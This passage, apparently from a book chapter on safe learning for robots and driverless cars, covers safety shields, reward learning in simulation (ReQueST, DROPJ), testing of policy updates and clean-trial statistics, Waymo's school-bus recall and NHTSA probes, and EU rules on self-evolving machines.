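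A shield's guarantee is a mathematical proof about a model, so in the real world it is only as reliable as the sensors, the rule and the estimate of braking distance. If the shield overestimates the distance to the laptop by 25 centimetres, it will stop the cup too late. The shield also needs a safe action to switch to, which a car at motorway speed doesn't always have, and the robot has to be able to carry it out.

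Somebody also has to translate ordinary rules, such as "keep drinks away from electronics", into logic. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could do this. In its notation, the rule is G, for "always", followed by a condition such as "not (drink near laptop)". A program found that 71.4% of GPT-5.5's formulas, 76.4% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 84.5% of DeepSeek-V3.1's were logically equivalent to the correct ones. A shield built directly from these translations would enforce a wrong rule in at least one case out of seven.

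The same framework checks what simulated robots do. It combines several attempts at a plan into a branching tree and looks for any branch that breaks a rule. GPT-5.5's plans were both safe and successful 86.9% of the time. When a simulated robot acted on its decisions in a different set of tasks, only 51.7% of attempts were both safe and successful. Gemma 3 27B had the best safety score for execution, 77.3%, but it completed just 30.5% of its tasks, and a robot that achieves little has fewer chances to do harm. Zhan and colleagues state that their checks give no formal guarantee because they cover only a sample of possible attempts.

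### Learning about danger without meeting it

A robot could also do its dangerous learning in simulation. ReQueST, a method Reddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, learns a simulator from recordings of past behaviour and searches it for situations in which a person's judgement would be most informative, including dangerous ones. The person labels these situations, a reward model trains on the labels, and the process repeats. The robot acts in the real world only after this process ends. In 2022 Rahtz and colleagues tested ReQueST in a three-dimensional virtual environment with feedback from real people, and the trained agent behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as one trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

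The search is slow, though. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, measured more than three minutes of computing for each clip in a simple racing game. Reaching ReQueST's highest score with its lowest rate of driving on the grass took 75 clips, so the person spent about four hours waiting. Their own method, DROPJ, has the person produce the clips:

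1. A learned simulator trains on recordings of earlier driving, 600 of them for the basic game.
2. A person drives in the simulator for about five minutes, and deliberately leaves the road now and then.
3. The person watches pairs of clips from these drives and marks each one as safe or unsafe. If both are safe, they say which is better.
4. The system trains a reward model on the answers.
5. The car imagines many possible sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model, carries out the first few actions of the best one, and plans again.

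The third step gives the reward model a reason along with each choice. If only one clip is safe, the model is trained to predict a 100% probability that the person prefers it. If both are safe, the target is 75% for the better one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 75% corresponds to a reward difference of about 1.1 points, so training on a preference between two safe clips stops pushing their scores apart once they differ by that much. Training on a safety preference keeps pushing the scores apart, because no finite difference gives 100%. It also pushes twice as hard when the model starts out undecided.

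Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a theorem that such reward models put safety first. Their argument shows only that safety answers have more influence on training. A large enough gain in speed can still outweigh a small risk in the total reward.

In ten test drives per method, DROPJ's car spent significantly less time on the grass than cars trained on preferences alone. It slowed down for bends and scored lower on progress than the better of the two preference-only versions. Giving reasons added little work, since 500 answers took about 66 minutes with reasons and about 60 without. By comparison, an ordinary reinforcement learning agent spent around 50,000 steps on the grass while learning to drive.

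Wrong answers did more damage when they were about unsafe clips. The car still mostly kept off the grass when the researchers scrambled 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips. When they corrupted the answers about unsafe clips, the car coped to some extent with up to 10% of them wrong, but not with more than 15%.

DROPJ's car did no damage while learning because it never left the simulator. The simulator relies on earlier recordings and can't predict failures unless the recordings include some. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging failures that do little damage, such as having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. The simulator also has to resemble the place where the robot will work. The car coped when the researchers changed the colour of the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both. All the tests took place in a game, with recordings from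 the game standing in for real-world ones, so nobody has yet shown that an hour of feedback would be enough for a robot in a real kitchen.

### Testing a changed policy

None of these methods determines whether an update is safe to release. RECAP works in batches, so developers have time to run tests between rounds, but LWD updates so rapidly that they have almost none. Developers with more time can combine several checks.

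| Step | What engineers do | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Run the new policy on a fixed list of situations that the old one handled | The dangerous situation isn't on the list |
| Simulation replay | Rebuild recorded situations and let the new policy act in them | Simulated people may not react as real ones would |
| Staged release | Send the update to a few robots first, then to more | A rare fault may not show up in a small group |
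| Rollback | Return the robots to the old policy after a problem | The harm has already happened, or the old policy has the same fault |

A regression test checks whether an update has damaged existing skills, including through forgetting. The overall score can improve despite such damage. For example, the old policy might fail 10 tests out of 1,000 and the new one only 8, but if the old policy passed 5 of those 8, the update has introduced five new failures. One of them might be a failure to stop for a crawling baby. Engineers should therefore check each test that went from a pass to a fail rather than the overall score, and failing certain tests should be enough to block the release.

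Replay becomes unreliable as soon as the new policy acts differently from the recorded robot. If the recorded robot went first through a doorway and the new one waits, a person recorded nearby still follows the old path, perhaps straight through the simulated robot. Simulated people who react to the robot solve this problem, but the test then depends on how realistic their reactions are.

To prepare for rollback, a company needs to keep the old policy working with the current cameras and motors. It also needs to decide what a robot should do if the order to roll back arrives in the middle of a task, such as when it is holding a full cup.

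### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose each run fails with probability p. The probability that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. After n clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

So 300 clean runs support a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs, or about 47,000 runs if one of them fails. At a minute per coffee delivery, 30,000 runs take one robot 500 hours, or a fleet of 16 robots about 31 hours without a break.

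The runs also have to be independent and typical of the robot's later work. If the robot misjudges glass tables and none of the test kitchens has one, even a million deliveries without a failure won't reveal the fault.

Strictly speaking, the count of clean runs returns to zero when the policy changes, because those runs tested the old policy. A company that updates its robots every week would need 30,000 new trials a week. Engineers can reduce this work by running both policies on the same recorded situations and concentrating new trials on those where the policies produce different movements. This is reasonable if the recordings cover the situations that matter, though small differences can add up over a long run and lead the robot into situations that aren't in any recording.

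A staged release tests an update in real use, but the first stage may provide too few trials to reveal a rare fault. Suppose an update introduces a fault that occurs once in every 10,000 deliveries. Ten robots that each make 50 deliveries a day complete 3,500 in a week, so there is about a 30% chance that the fault appears at all in that time. After the update reaches the full fleet of 1,000 robots, the fault appears about five times a day.

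Waiting for more evidence can also cause harm. If the old policy fails once in every 1,000 deliveries, the same fleet has 50 failures a day while engineers test a replacement. The company can often avoid choosing between a bad policy and an untested one by restricting what the robots do in the meantime, for example by letting them carry only cold, closed bottles.

### Waymo's learning loops

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* outlines how the company's driverless taxis learn. It describes three systems built on the same underlying model: a Driver that plans the car's path, a Simulator, and a Critic that evaluates driving. Waymo uses large versions of each system to train smaller ones, which are fast enough to run on a car or to evaluate hundreds of millions of simulated miles.

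An inner loop trains the Driver by reinforcement learning in the Simulator, with rewards and penalties based on its actions. An outer loop learns from the road:

1. The Critic flags poor driving in recordings of cars that drove themselves.
2. The system generates better alternatives to what the car did.
3. The Driver trains on these alternatives.
4. Waymo tests the result in the Simulator, and the Critic checks that the problem has gone.
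5. Waymo releases the new Driver only after its safety process finds no unreasonable risk.

Waymo used to rely mainly on recordings of people driving, but its cars now cover far more miles by themselves. In each car, a separate layer of software checks the Waymo Driver's planned path before the car follows it, much like a shield.

The arrangement separates learning from release, and simulated crashes hurt nobody. Its weak point may be that the Driver, Simulator and Critic share a model. If that model tends to miss some detail of a scene, the Driver may fail to respond to it, the Simulator may leave it out, and the Critic may not flag the error. Waymo reports that its cars have less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. That is a strong overall record, but an average over all driving can hide a fault in one rare situation.

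### The school-bus failures

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. In October 2025 the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. Because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had very likely happened before.

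A software update had caused the problem. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed, the cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, when a car had stopped for a school bus, its software could classify it as blocking the bus and make it drive on. The feature had not caused this problem before, and the new prediction method may well have worked better in general, but the combination caused the fault. A regression test would have caught it only if the test had a car wait at a stopped bus long enough for the fault to appear.

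Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. In October engineers noticed that cases were becoming more frequent and traced the cause. On 30 October a safety committee approved a fix outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

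By 20 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had used cameras on its buses to count 19 violations by Waymo's cars. Five came after Waymo had told the district that updates were in place, according to The Robot Report. That doesn't prove that the fix had failed, because some cars were still waiting for it until 17 November. The district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo would stop at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall.

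Waymo filed the recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. All of them already had the new software, so the recall only put the earlier fix on the public record. "Holding the highest safety standards means recognizing when our behavior should be better," the company said in a statement quoted in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* (Shepardson, 2025).

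### Data from Austin's buses

Around the same time, Waymo and the district collected data together. In early December the district provided a car park and seven buses from different manufacturers, Waymo brought two cars, and they worked for four hours, according to the district's transport director in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo confirms in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* that it took part in "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions". Neither account establishes whether Waymo trained on the recordings or only studied them.

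A four-hour session can supply useful examples of how bus lights look, but it is too short to show that a fix works. If each car had met a bus every five minutes, the session would have produced 96 encounters, and handling all of them correctly would only have shown that the failure rate was below about 3%.

Well after Waymo had finished installing the fix, the district recorded further violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, by which time its total had reached 24.

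The January case had a different cause from the one in the recall report. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

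The car was unsure, so it waited and asked a person, as the robots in the off-switch game are supposed to do, but the person's answer was wrong. An update to the driving software can't fully fix that. If Waymo also trained its cars on assistants' answers, the wrong "No" would become a wrong label, though the company hasn't said publicly that it does this.

Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers is harder than either side suggests, because no published figures give the number of violations per encounter with a school bus. The district had issued more than 7,000 violations to other vehicles, so Waymo's 24 were a tiny share. An assistant chief of the district's police replied that about 98% of the people ticketed in the first semester didn't get a second ticket. Since all of Waymo's cars run the same software, it's fair to expect them all to learn from one mistake, but the fleet also meets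 far more school buses than one driver does.

### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from the filing that most of the school bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished installing its fix. The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds that Atlanta's schools had recorded six violations, and that in one of the Austin cases a car stopped briefly, then moved off while a student was crossing.

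Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March". *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) also reports this reply.

Neither statement settles whether the fix worked. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and NHTSA could count up to a year of incidents after it, so most incidents could have happened after the fix even if the rate had dropped sharply. The rate can't be calculated because NHTSA keeps the total confidential. A majority does show that the failures continued after the fix. Waymo's months without a citation are encouraging, but they include the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a citation requires a camera or a police officer to catch the car. A recall query is a set of questions rather than a finding, though it can lead NHTSA to demand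 another recall.

The known evidence is consistent with a fix that removed one cause of the cars' errors around school buses but left others. If so, the mistake was to treat the repair of a known fault as proof that the cars now behaved correctly around the buses.

Waymo issued two more recalls in November 2026, each covering 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that one concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes and the other concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when police signalled by hand. Waymo counted eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and the company then stopped freeway trips nationwide. It had also restricted freeway driving earlier in the year, when NHTSA published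 a recall over closed construction zones. By 20 April it had tightened its weather limits too, as NHTSA notes in a recall over cars that could drive into standing water. Such restrictions lose the company business, but they take effect at once and don't depend on a policy learning the right behaviour. Waymo turned down the equivalent restriction for the school bus problem.

### What the law requires when a machine changes

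Most product law grew up around machines that stay the same after sale, and lawmakers have begun to adapt it.

| Law | Date | What it requires when a machine changes |
|---|---|---|
| US vehicle-safety law | In force | Manufacturers report safety defects and fix them free of charge, but need no federal approval before an update |
| UN Regulation 156 | All new vehicles in the EU since July 2024 | Manufacturers check whether an update affects an approved system, and keep track of software versions |
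| EU Product Liability Directive | Products put on the market after 9 December 2026 | Courts consider a product's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective |
| EU Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Manufacturers assess in advance how a machine's behaviour may evolve |

UN Regulation 156 requires a form of rollback. If an update fails to install, the car must return to its previous software or a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover an update that installs correctly but makes the car drive badly. Manufacturers have a reason to prevent both problems, because the Product Liability Directive can make them liable for defects caused by updates under their control or by their failure to supply a necessary safety update.

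The Machinery Regulation deals most directly with learning robots, although it doesn't cover cars and leaves some household appliances to other EU rules. It refers to "self-evolving behaviour", and its main duties for such machines are these:

- The manufacturer's risk assessment has to include hazards that it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.
- The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space.
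- It must be possible at all times to correct the machine so that it stays safe.
- Software-based safety systems have to record data about their safety decisions, and the manufacturer keeps the data for a year.
- A log of safety software versions has to remain available for five years after each upload.

An independent body has to assess a machine-learning system before sale if the system has self-evolving behaviour and performs a safety function. A coffee robot's learned policy could avoid this assessment if a separate, fixed system stopped the arm near people. The rule encourages the design Carey recommended for shutdown mechanisms, in which safety depends on a small module that engineers can verify. But the Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear how far these duties extend to a policy that stays frozen between updates.

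Someone who modifies a machine can also take on the manufacturer's legal duties. This happens if the manufacturer didn't plan the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures. A care home that retrained its robots on its own recordings could take on these duties. An update that the original manufacturer foresaw and assessed doesn't count as such a modification. This exception rewards planning, but it also lets the manufacturer decide how broadly to describe its plans. The EU's AI Act treats planned learning in high-risk systems in much the same way, though its duties for AI built into products have yet to take effect.

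None of these laws states how many clean trials an update needs. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal from the company Wybe Labs, would limit a robot's independence according to how it learns. On a scale from 0 to 5, a robot could reach level 4 if its policy is frozen or its updates need approval, and level 3 if it learns on site. A robot that learns from a fleet could reach only level 2, with supervision, unless each site approved its updates.

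In one of Eide and Holt's examples, a robot in a care home would have to work for at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. They acknowledge that nobody has validated these numbers, and 400 hours is probably too short. One intervention in that time is compatible with a true rate of about 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit. The robot would need 1,200 hours without any intervention to show that it met the standard, and it might have to start again after an update.
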